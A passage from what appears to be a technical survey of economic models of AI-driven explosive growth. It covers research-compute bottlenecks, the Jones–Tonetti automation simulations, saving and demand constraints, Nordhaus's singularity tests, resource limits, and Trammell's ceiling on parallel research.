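The doubling would be strong evidence against a low ceiling if Anthropic's research computing had stayed constant. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of thinking could more than double the pace of software research. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that research computing probably grew too, since a company has a strong incentive to buy more chips for its researchers when they become more productive. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as the explanation, but computing for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for growth in this input reduces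 AI's share of the acceleration from 80 per cent to below half.

Redwood's formula shows why the correction is so large. If labour and research computing both double, research doubles, and computing accounts for 45 per cent of the gain. The exact share is uncertain because Tadepalli infers the growth in computing from Anthropic's incentives instead of observing it. Still, faster progress while both inputs grow is weak evidence of what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli's own model of an explosion, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, deliberately leaves out limits on experiments, so its results can't be used to settle this question either.

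### Data that could distinguish the cases

One test would compare companies with different ratios of chips to staff. Suppose two companies have equally good researchers, but one has ten times as much computing power for experiments. If computing power and research labor start with equal weights at the company with less computing power, the other should progress 1.8 times as fast with σ at 0.5, 3.2 times as fast with σ at 1 and 4.6 times as fast with σ at 2.58. In practice, companies with more chips may also attract better researchers, and companies learn from one another's discoveries, so the comparison would need data on how each company changes over time.

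A sudden change in one input would be more informative. When a new data centre opens, research computing can jump while the number of researchers stays nearly constant. Progress should then rise sharply if experiments had been the bottleneck, and much less if ideas had been. The recent jump in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does with little supervision was a sudden change in the labour input. Estimating σ from it would require monthly figures for experimental computing and software efficiency over the same period.

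A company's research budget also gives evidence about σ. As AI makes thinking cheaper, the share spent on experiments will grow if σ is below one and shrink if it is above one. Cunningham and colleagues, among others, want companies to publish these budgets. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first snapshot of how the company allocates computing, but estimating σ would take a series of snapshots.

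OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research computing used for internal coding could reflect a high σ, but AI was also becoming able to do new tasks during those months, which increases spending on it whatever σ is. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments with random computing budgets, which could separate the two effects if the company held the AI model constant and gave some teams more agents and others more chips. If σ is close to zero and experiments are the scarce input, only the teams with more chips would speed up.

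## Simulating gradual automation of the United States economy

Experiments with computing budgets could measure the bottlenecks inside a few AI companies. But the wider economy also depends on tasks such as wiring houses and negotiating contracts, and nobody can run a controlled experiment on all of them. Jones and Tonetti instead estimate how much such tasks have held back American growth since 1950, and use those estimates to simulate the future. This is the most developed attempt so far, though they warn in the March 2026 version that the numbers may change.

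### What automation has added to growth

In the model, production needs a fixed set of tasks, and firms do each one with people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3. Most estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital are between 0.3 and 0.7, but they partly reflect firms moving tasks from people to machines, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. Data on computers also suggests an elasticity below one, because computers' share of American business income has fallen from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent even though computing power has grown enormously.

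Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first. A firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so its costs on that day stay the same. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. This gives

productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Productivity here means output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. The baseline is human improvement plus everything else, such as better products.

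To separate these terms, Jones and Tonetti need the automation rate, the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. No statistical agency records it, so they asked ChatGPT to list at least a hundred essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. Across private business, the estimated automated share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, which means an automation rate of 1.7 per cent a year.

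They also assume that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labour, on average, as the other tasks people still do. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines do well at chess and long calculations, which people find hard, but badly at walking and seeing, which people find easy. Firms therefore tend to start by automating work that takes people a lot of time.

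In private business, labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 per cent a year. Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points, and leaves a baseline of about −0.1. Total productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year, so machines must have contributed the 1.3 points above that baseline. Their share of income was 35 per cent, so they must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people (the rounded figures give 3.7).

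| Sector | Automation rate | Machines' lead over people, at least | Growth lost without new automation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950–2023 | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950–2021 | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers, 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987–2017 | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail, 1987–2017 | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software, 1987–2017 | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

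The lead is at least 3 points in every sector. The last column shows how much lower productivity growth would have been if firms had stopped automating new tasks after the first year. Machines would still have improved, but only at a fixed set of tasks that mattered less and less.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. In their January draft, which put the lead at 5 points or more, Jones and Tonetti called that judgement the key "weak link" in their work. If the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The rate would be that low if machines did 64 per cent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81, and counting tasks is unlikely to be precise enough to tell those two shares apart. Changing the elasticity matters less, since the bound is 2.2 points with σ at 0.1 and 6.2 with σ at 0.5.

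### What infinite software would be worth

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti ask how much output would rise if some tasks became free and unlimited. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. With σ at one half, tasks combine like the stages of a job done one after another. If the job takes 100 hours and software takes two of them, infinitely fast software cuts the job to 98 hours, so output rises by a factor of 100/98, or about 2 per cent.

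In general, if the unlimited tasks now receive a share s of spending, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of spending | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work, one third | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of all inputs | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* includes a similar calculation. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the essay calculates that GDP would rise by 19 per cent if AI replaced half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives the same increase when σ is 0.2.

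The formula holds the inputs to all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out the effect of displaced workers moving to other work. Suppose machines take over cognitive work worth a third of output, or half of all labour income. If the displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks and do them equally well, each of those tasks gets twice as many people. With σ at 0.3, output rises by 48 per cent instead of 19.

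Today's spending shares can also mislead because they cover only what a technology does today. In 2000, the same formula with σ at one half would have put the value of infinite computing at 4.5 per cent of output. That would have been a reasonable limit for the tasks computers did then, but it would have missed every task they took over later. Similarly, AI could add more than the 2 per cent calculated for software if it can also do the work of lawyers and engineers. Jones and Tonetti treat the calculation as a warm-up, and in their full model the set of automated tasks grows.

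Jones also points out that bottlenecks slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm. AI has to help with nearly every task before output rises much, but a criminal using it to hack the financial system needs to break only one part of it.

### Letting ideas and automation feed each other

In the forward model, research uses the same mix of human and machine tasks as the rest of the economy and receives a constant share of output. λ is 1 and β is 3, close to the estimate for the whole American economy. Each 1 per cent increase in the stock of ideas, A, makes people 0.5 per cent better at their tasks. It makes machines 4.13 per cent better in one version of the model and 9.96 per cent better in the other.

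Nobody sets the pace of automation from outside. New ideas improve machines, firms hand over another task whenever a machine becomes cheaper than a worker, and the extra output pays for more research and more machines. The strength of this feedback is

Φ = r × (human gain + s/(1 − s) × machine gain)

where r is one third, the two gains are the percentages above, and s is the machines' share of income, which settles at about 0.36. Dividing by 1 − s accounts for reinvestment, as in the single-sector economy. If Φ is above one, growth is explosive even while people keep a shrinking set of tasks.

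The slower version extends the historical trend in private business, and the faster one assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Jones and Tonetti simulate each version under three different assumptions about the long run.

| | Past pattern continues | All machines improve as in computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
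| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in income per person, 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Machines eventually do every task | singularity | singularity before 2060 |
| Human share of tasks shrinks towards zero | growth rises towards 19% | singularity before 2060 |
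| People keep about 3% of tasks for ever | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | no singularity |

The March paper gives no date for the singularity in the slower version. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts it about two centuries away.

In Jones's May 2026 slides, both versions are slightly faster. Growth rises from 2.0 to 3.0 per cent over several decades in the slower version. In the faster version, it reaches 7.3 per cent in 2030 and 13 per cent in 2040.

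The fast path starts in 2020 with growth already above 4 per cent, and the American economy has not followed it. Its dates are therefore better read as years after the start. On this path, the singularity comes a little under 40 years after all machines begin to improve like computers. If that improvement began today, the singularity would come in the 2060s.

Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect the real transition to mix them. Jones also takes seriously the possibility that growth doesn't accelerate at all. On that view, electricity, engines and computers kept growth from falling below 2 per cent, and AI may be the next invention to do the same.

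### Whether AI will follow the historical trend

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who reviewed the model in July 2026, expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. The blogger argues that AI departed from its historical trend about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 barely show the change. The blogger also expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, after which growth would be limited by things like energy and no longer by the scarcity of human labour.

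The model doesn't rule out explosive growth, since output no longer depends on human labour once machines do every task. The disagreement is about how fast automation would happen. If the machines' share of income stays constant, growth of 30 per cent a year requires machines to take over about 17 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year. People's share of tasks would then halve every four years, whereas it has been halving every 41 years in private business and every 16 or 17 in the computer industry.

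A rate that high is not absurd, given the estimate from METR's time horizons that software progress halves people's share of AI research every seven months. But METR tests work that people do at a computer, and Bayesian Investor simply asserts that the pattern extends to physical tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing several tasks for decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones's favourite precedent is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 robot car race.

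Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. Some of his suggested changes would matter much more than others:

- **Research aimed at bottlenecks.** In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks, whereas real companies would concentrate on the tasks that hold them back. This would speed up automation, but companies had the same incentive in the past, so the historical rate already includes some of the effect.
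- **Digital workers.** Coey would add AI labour as a third input beside people and machines. The model already counts AI as a machine, so a new label changes little unless digital workers multiply faster than other machines or can do tasks that other machines can't.
- **Easier discovery.** AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would lower β. If β fell from 3 to 2, Φ in the slower version would rise from 0.95 to 1.43, well past the threshold.
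- **People and machines sharing a task.** If AI helps people do the tasks they keep, those tasks no longer improve by only 0.5 per cent a year. That figure sets long-run growth when some tasks stay human for ever, and Jones and Tonetti chose it by "introspection".

The last two changes could overturn the long-run results, and data from before 2023 can't settle either of them.

Another objection is that new production methods can avoid old bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti respond by defining tasks broadly. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite, and the model treats each new method as a more productive way to do the same task. They also note that when tasks complement one another, adding a new one can reduce output because it can become another bottleneck. They report that a version of the model in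 which new products bring new tasks gives many of the same predictions.

This answer works for the tractor but not for a method that makes a task unnecessary. The instructions for the car industry limited ChatGPT to tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today, so the data leave out any bottleneck that engineers have since eliminated. Avoiding bottlenecks may therefore have contributed more to past growth than the accounting shows, and AI could be good at that too.

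### How an explosive model can predict slow growth

When a path is a simple hyperbola, the earlier formula for the date of the singularity applies, with Φ − 1 in place of ε. Each path in the table starts at 2 per cent growth.

| Φ | Growth after 20 years | Growth after 40 years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.0% | 2.1% | year 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.5% | 3.3% | year 100 |
| 2.06 | 3.5% | 13% | year 47 |

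An economy can therefore be on an explosive path and still grow at an ordinary pace for a working lifetime, either because Φ is barely above one or because its initial growth rate is low.

Bottlenecks add a further delay. For the fast version, which starts at 4.2 per cent, the formula gives 23 years, but the full simulation takes nearly 40 because the formula applies the full strength of the feedback from the first day. In the simulation, people still do about a fifth of tasks at the start, and those tasks hold back output until machines do nearly all of them. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, also find slow automation alongside growth they call explosive. In their model, firms automate with data that production generates, and the last human tasks disappear very gradually.

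The slower version is so close to the threshold that its eventual kind of growth is almost arbitrary. With everything else unchanged, raising the machine lead from 3.6 to 3.9 points would push Φ above one, and the uncertainty in the ChatGPT data is far larger than that difference. The result switched between drafts. In the January draft, the feedback in the main scenario was strong enough for explosive growth, and output was 4 per cent above trend in 2040 and 19 per cent above it in 2060. In the March draft, the feedback was slightly too weak, and the gains were 3 and 13 per cent.

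The forecast for the next few decades is more robust than the long-run forecast, but only while the automation rate stays near its historical level. In the slower version, the three long-run assumptions give almost the same path for 75 years. Faster automation would change the path much sooner. Sustained growth of 10 per cent a year would require machines to take over about 6 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, more than three times the rate in private business since 1950.

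## Checking saving, investment and demand

Somebody has to pay for the machines, however fast automation could go. Nearly all the explosions described so far occur in models where people save and invest a constant share of output. But people who see an explosion coming might save less, or they might run out of things they want to buy.

### Why saving would not fall to zero

Economists describe the choice between spending and saving with the Euler equation. A household that plans well can't gain by moving a dollar of spending from this year to a later one, which implies

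growth rate of consumption = (return on saving − impatience) / η

Impatience is the yearly rate at which people discount their future wellbeing. η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 2, someone who expects to consume twice as much next year values an extra dollar next year a quarter as much as an extra dollar today. So even without impatience, they will save a dollar only if it at least quadruples by next year.

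Expecting an explosion can therefore discourage saving, but Trammell and Korinek argue that it can't discourage saving enough to prevent the explosion. Suppose people stopped saving halfway through. The stock of machines would stop growing and consumption would rise only slowly, but a new machine would still return many times its cost. Anyone who saved a dollar could have a fortune later, when consumption was barely higher, so not saving would be a mistake. Trammell and Korinek show this for the Type I explosion, in which machines do all of production and technology improves at a constant rate. The return on saving then grows exponentially, so the value of a saved dollar grows as a double exponential, and consumption must too if η is constant. The case for saving is stronger still before a finite-time singularity, because the value of a saved dollar grows without bound as the date approaches.

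The same equation shows roughly where the saving rate ends up. The machine stock grows at the saving rate times output per machine, and the return on saving is the machines' share of income times output per machine. Once returns are very high, impatience hardly matters. If consumption and the machine stock also grow at about the same rate, then

saving rate = machines' share of income / η

If η is 2 and 80 per cent of income goes to machines, people would save about 40 per cent of output, twice the share the United States invests now. If η is 5, they would save 16 per cent.

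A lower saving rate delays the singularity. In the next table, machines do all production and research, λ is 1 and β is 3. Technology initially improves by 1 per cent a year. Machines never wear out, and each initially produces output worth a quarter of its cost every year.

| Saving rate | Years to singularity |
|---|---|
| 40% | 48 |
| 20% | 84 |
| 10% | 145 |
| 5% | 251 |
| 1% | 868 |
| 0% | none |

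Each halving of the saving rate makes the wait about 1.7 times as long. Low saving does more damage if machines lose 5 per cent of their value each year. Below a saving rate of about 12 per cent, the machine stock in this example then shrinks to nothing before technology improves enough to reverse the decline. But the example leaves out human workers. Saving from their output would keep some machines running until technology improved enough for the stock to grow again.

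Growth can also be very fast without any improvement in technology. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) hold technology and computer prices constant and ask when output would grow by more than 30 per cent a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth. If an AI system that replaces a worker costs 15,000 dollars, a saving rate of 20 per cent is enough. By their formula, a saving rate of 10 per cent is enough if the system costs about 5,600 dollars, so a few years of falling computer prices could make up for the lower saving.

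### What could still stop it

Impatience is a weak obstacle to saving, because the return on investment passes any fixed number before a singularity. Someone who discounts the future by 10 per cent a year needs a return ten percentage points higher than someone who doesn't discount it. A constant yearly risk that the government will seize the machines has the same effect as extra impatience.

A risk or tax that rises with returns reduces saving more. If the government takes 90 per cent of all returns, people save a tenth as much. In the table's economy with η at 2, the saving rate would approach 4 per cent instead of 40, and at 4 per cent the singularity takes about 300 years. That delay is long enough for most purposes, but a government that invested the tax revenue itself would largely undo it. If owners are certain to lose everything before the singularity, its unbounded returns give them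 no reason to save.

Owners don't have to foresee the explosion to invest heavily, because machines are profitable now. Suppose they expect this year's return to last for ever. Someone who lives off their wealth, with η at 2 and impatience of 1 per cent, then saves 40 per cent of their income when the return is 5 per cent and 49 per cent when it is 50 per cent.

The serious exception is an η that rises without limit as people get richer. Each further gain in consumption is then worth so little that the saving rate falls towards zero. But the saving rate must also fall fast enough to prevent the singularity. In the table's economy, it must fall by at least 44 per cent every time output rises tenfold.

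Trammell and Korinek also cite evidence that people who live mainly off capital save more than those who live off wages. Automation shifts income towards the first group, which would raise saving. In other models they describe, retired people own most of the capital and spend it. But whoever saves will own a growing share of the economy. If the owners of 1 per cent of the machines save half their returns while everyone else only maintains what they have, the savers will own half the machines after 48 years at a return of 20 per cent, or after 11 years at a return of 100 per cent. A few owners who keep saving could therefore eventually restore the feedback loop.

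None of this affects the software loop, which runs on a fixed stock of chips and needs no new saving.

### Whether investors would pay for research

High returns on machines don't guarantee high returns on research. A company that invents a better process profits from it only until a rival invents something better. Suppose an invention earns 10 million dollars a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent. The invention is worth 67 million dollars if there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a rival replaces it, but only 9.5 million if a rival replaces it after one year on average.

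Trammell and Korinek point out that an explosion can be prevented in models where machines already do all the research, because progress can't become so fast that inventions no longer repay their cost. In one such model, by Aghion and colleagues, each innovation needs two stages of research. Automating one stage shortens the profitable life of the other, and growth falls.

This limit is weaker if AI also makes research cheaper. In the example, research still pays if the cost of an invention falls along with its value, by a factor of more than seven. Companies can also keep their methods secret, and governments can fund research that earns no profit.

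Actual spending suggests that investors expect large returns. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use investment data to estimate the productivity gains that would justify the spending. The five largest American technology firms spent 380 billion dollars on capital goods in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were about double that. In the paper's model, this spending is justified if a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. Expected long-run growth is then about 7 per cent a year, with a lot of risk.

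A low interest rate is weak evidence that investors have dismissed the possibility of transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer, or who expect AI to kill them, have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer higher rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) argues that such expectations could change saving years before the technology arrives. It builds on work by Chow and colleagues, who found that long-term interest rates rise when people forecast that the technology will arrive soon. But risk pushes safe rates down. With η at 1, certainty that growth will be five points higher would raise the interest rate by five points, while in Wachter and Wachter's model the safe rate rises by only about half a point.

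### Three different worries about demand

The oldest worry is that people will eventually have all they want. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes expected that growth would leave his grandchildren's generation wondering how to fill its leisure. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, notes that almost a century later people show no sign of satiation with goods or leisure. They do get enough of particular goods, such as flour, but then spend their money on something else. Only satiation with everything, including things nobody has invented yet, would make η rise without limit.

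A more likely problem is that spending shifts to whatever stays scarce. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as work that customers may still want humans to do. Nordhaus studies this shift with two goods, information and handicrafts. Suppose output per worker grows by 20 per cent a year in information and 1 per cent in handicrafts, and people at first spend half their money on each. Consumption then grows by 10.5 per cent. If the goods are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, growth falls to about 3.5 per cent after 20 years because most spending has moved to handicrafts. If the elasticity is 2, growth rises to 19.6 per cent over the same period. Growth can never exceed 20 per cent, so Nordhaus concludes that a shift in demand can raise growth but can't produce a singularity by itself.

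He then checked how American spending had shifted across 89 categories of consumption from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest generally took a slightly smaller share of spending, which is Baumol's cost disease, but this slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology's share of spending instead rose as its prices fell, though its six categories showed no consistent pattern.

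The third worry is about measurement, because GDP growth weights each good by what people spend on it. If goods made by robots are 5 per cent of spending and their output doubles in a year, they add about five points to measured growth, even if they are most of what the economy physically produces. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth by measured output, and require statistics at least as good as today's, including the value of new products. By that definition, an economy could fill deserts with solar panels and robots without growing explosively. A finite-time singularity in technology or in the number of machines could therefore occur without appearing in GDP.

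### Machines that build machines for satiated people

Investment could physically keep the loop going even if consumers wanted nothing more. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build more machines without human help, but people are still needed to make consumer goods. If the machine stock grows by 30 per cent a year and machines have a weight of one third in making consumer goods, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year. If machines and people are harder to substitute in those goods than this example assumes, consumption grows even more slowly, while the machine stock still grows by 30 per cent.

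Somebody must still want the additional machines. A private company eventually has to sell something to a customer, and Wachter and Wachter warn that the big technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow as fast as their spending. Investment without consumer demand could last for some years but probably not for decades. Governments don't need to sell to customers, and Nordhaus sees very strong incentives to automate warfare because the side with the better technology may win everything. An army needs to be stronger than its rivals, so no fixed number of machines is enough. Owners who want to fund research, live longer or settle other planets would also keep investing.

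Satiation therefore doesn't reliably slow growth. It does so only if nearly everyone who controls machines, including states that fear one another, loses interest in having more.

### Nordhaus's tests and their update

Nordhaus thought a singularity could come only from the supply side, through an elasticity of substitution above one between information machines and other inputs. He simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, machines that become 10 per cent more productive each year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth accelerates slowly for decades and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Output stays finite at every date, which makes this a Type I explosion as defined here. For his tests, Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year.

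Nordhaus derived six signs that such an economy should show and looked for them in American data. He published the final version of his study in 2021. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, last updated in July 2026, keeps three of the signs and adds new ones. The table compares the 2017 results with those in the update.

| Sign | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
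|---|---|---|
| Machines replace labour easily (elasticity above one) | unclear, close to one | dropped as too hard to track |
| Productivity growth is rising | no, it peaked in the 1950s | no change from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | yes, by about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | strong evidence |
| Capital is rising relative to output | no, falling slowly | dropped, since it could move either way |
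| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | yes, but slowly | mild to strong evidence |
| Statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | no sign of it outside information technology | dropped for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line. His simulation suggested that growth passes 20 per cent when capital earns about 80 per cent of income. If the trend since 2000 continued, capital would reach that share around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to make up about 80 per cent of all capital. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

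The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and sees no decisive evidence. Real interest rates and electricity generation are among the mild ones, while output and productivity growth are neutral. The "strong" label is generous because the method compares each series with its 2010 level, so a share that continues an older upward trend can qualify. Capital's share qualified this way, and much of its rise came before modern AI.

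One of the new indicators is more directly related to the mechanism of an explosion. It measures the share of spending on a product that goes to the owners of machines, counting every supplier in the chain. At 100 per cent, machines would make the product with no paid human work at any stage. For electronics, this share is flat or falling slightly, so machines are not yet close to building machines by themselves.

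These results are good evidence that no explosion had begun in the wider economy by mid-2026, but poor evidence about future explosions that begin in research. Trammell and Korinek note that a theory in which the explosion begins in research predicts very little warning in economic data. Nordhaus also assumes, by extending straight lines, that the next decades will resemble the last ones, which is the point in dispute.

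### Land and energy

A fully automated economy would still need land, minerals and energy. According to Trammell and Korinek, natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, and humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the ground.

The effect of a fixed factor depends on the kind of explosion. If land has a constant 5 per cent share, the Type I explosion becomes steady exponential growth at 20 times the growth rate of technology. Output would still grow by 20 per cent a year if technology improved by 1 per cent a year.

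A finite-time singularity is still possible when production depends on land. Once machines do all the work in production, land's share replaces labour's share in the reinvestment condition. If β is 3.1, λ is 1 and land's share is 5 per cent, machines then need to do more than about 16 per cent of research (3.1 × 5 per cent).

The network model of Davidson and colleagues, which separates software, hardware and general technology, is even less sensitive. Its threshold when all sectors automate equally is 13 per cent of tasks. Suppose resources earn 10 per cent of income, taken from the machines' 40 per cent. An increase in output now pays for fewer new machines, so reinvestment multiplies it by 1/0.7 instead of 1/0.6. The condition becomes

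(1 + 5 + 0.46 + 0.86) × automated share > 1

and the threshold rises only to 14 per cent. The first two numbers, for software and hardware research, don't change, and they account for 6 of the original 7.53. Without those two sectors, the same fixed factor would raise the threshold from 65 to 76 per cent. The small effect therefore relies on better chips and software multiplying the AI workforce without using more land or energy.

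There is some support for that. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s. But an efficient chip still needs a factory, and robots have to move physical things.

All these calculations hold resources' share of income constant, which requires an elasticity of substitution between machines and resources of one. If machines can't easily replace resources, that share rises as machines multiply. With all research automated and β at 3.1, growth stops accelerating when the share reaches 32 per cent. Starting from 5 per cent, and with an elasticity of 0.5, this happens once the ratio of machines to resources has grown about ninefold. Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity is often well below one in the short run but rises over longer periods, so a fast explosion would face a tighter limit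 than a slow one.

Energy use can also grow before it becomes a fixed factor. If it grew by 30 per cent a year, it would take at least 32 years to match the energy in all the sunlight that reaches the ground. Within that limit, output could grow enormously, but explosive growth on Earth could not last for many decades unless each unit of output needed much less energy.

### Letting a model choose its investment

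Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) replaces the fixed saving rate with the choices of an imaginary planner, who divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing capacity, and research on chips and software. The planner aims to make a typical household's consumption over time as valuable as possible. The planner also decides how much computing power to use for training larger systems, which can do more kinds of tasks, and how much for running existing ones, which supplies more digital workers. Automation raises output, which pays for the next round of investment.

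Building quickly costs extra in the model, so the planner can't turn all of next year's output into chip factories at a reasonable price. Users can also add a fixed factor, limits on energy and hardware, and two reasons for investing too little. The first is that investors don't know how much computing power automation requires and revise their beliefs as they see results. The second is that they ignore some of the benefits their research brings to others.

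Growth is still fast when the saving rate is chosen rather than fixed. Trammell and Korinek report that the calibrated model predicts nearly complete automation of research and development within several years, followed by rapid growth, though they consider parts of it speculative.

The basic version of *GATE* is close to the best case for investment, because its planner knows the future and counts every benefit. Real investors do neither, and they compete with one another. But *GATE* leaves out all technological progress outside AI, which slows growth in the model. It also can't be used to settle the argument about demand, because its households don't choose between work and leisure, don't change what they buy as they get richer, and all have the same tastes. Their spending therefore can't shift towards childcare or live music.

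## Checking limits on parallel work and on the length of each research cycle

Even unlimited investment may not speed up research beyond some point. But in the idea production function, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any length of time, however short. Suppose 100 engineers take a year to double the productivity of a factory that builds robots. With λ at one half, the function implies that 276 billion equally good engineers would do it in ten minutes.

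In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) uses a factory like this to argue that the equation can't hold for such large numbers. Engineers have to identify a possible improvement, build it and test it, and they probably need several rounds of this before the factory works better. The extra engineers also can't repeat what the first 100 did, because a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing.

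### A ceiling on useful research effort

Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools that let people or machines divide research into separate tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would be one such tool, because engineers could test many changes at once. In the notation used here, his argument becomes

usable effort = the smaller of E and P

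growth rate of A = c × (usable effort)^λ × A^(−β)

where P is the most research effort that today's tools can put to use.

This ceiling is different from a low λ. Economists often explain a λ below one by saying that research is hard to do in parallel, and *Estimating Idea Production* interprets the evidence this way. But with a constant λ of one half, each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by 41 per cent, however large the workforce is. With a ceiling, doublings beyond P add nothing until the tools improve. Trammell thinks the tools have usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers mattered more than the ceiling. If so, historical estimates of λ and β can't show where the ceiling is, because research rarely reached it.

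Now let machines do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that E = C × A, and suppose the ceiling rises in proportion to A^θ (theta). If θ is at least one, the ceiling rises as fast as research effort or faster, and the usual test applies. If θ is below one, research effort eventually outgrows the ceiling. From then on

growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λθ − β)

This gives a singularity only if λθ is greater than β, or θ is greater than 1/r. Trammell's three cases follow:

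- If θ is at least 1 and r is above 1, there is an ordinary explosion.
- If θ is between 1/r and 1, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If θ equals 1/r, growth is exponential. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

Below 1/r, growth fades. If r is below 1 to begin with, no ceiling is needed to prevent an explosion.

The table uses λ = 1, r = 1.386 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, and assumes that the ceiling already limits research at the start.

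| θ | Rise in the ceiling when A doubles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | singularity in month 23 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 times | singularity in month 36 |
| 0.8 | 1.74 times | singularity in month 83 |
| 0.72 | 1.65 times | A doubles every 4.5 months for ever |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | doubling time reaches 14 months after five years |

A ceiling has much less effect if it starts well above current research effort. It can still rule out a singularity, but progress can speed up a lot first. Suppose the ceiling starts 100 times higher than current effort and θ is 0.5. Research effort then reaches it in month 21 or 22, when software is 10,000 times as efficient as at the start and progress is 13 times as fast. Progress slows after that, but doesn't fall back to its original pace until software is about a billion times as efficient.

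Trammell expects the switch from people to machines to immediately raise the ceiling a great deal, because copies of an AI system can share what they know without years of training. But copies of today's systems also share their biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

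After that jump, raising the ceiling further also takes research. Suppose coordination tools have their own returns to research, and the same ceiling limits the effort spent on improving them. A singularity then requires returns above 1 for both software and coordination tools, and nobody has estimated the returns for coordination tools. If they are exactly 1, the ceiling rises exponentially at best, and software can't grow faster than exponentially for long.

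Current AI research teams show that coordination matters, but they are small. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested several ways of organising AI agents on tasks that included speeding up programs for graphics processors. When the agents shared their experience and had specialised roles, their programs took 1.9 to 27.5 per cent less time to run than those from agents working independently, and 1.3 to 33.9 per cent less than those from agents that shared experience but had no roles. Indiscriminate sharing can make every agent settle on the same approach too early. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a team of 16 AI researchers, of which at most eight work at the same time. They have to propose ideas one after another to avoid duplicates. We can't infer much from either result about the limit on parallel work for a million agents.

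### Research as a series of steps

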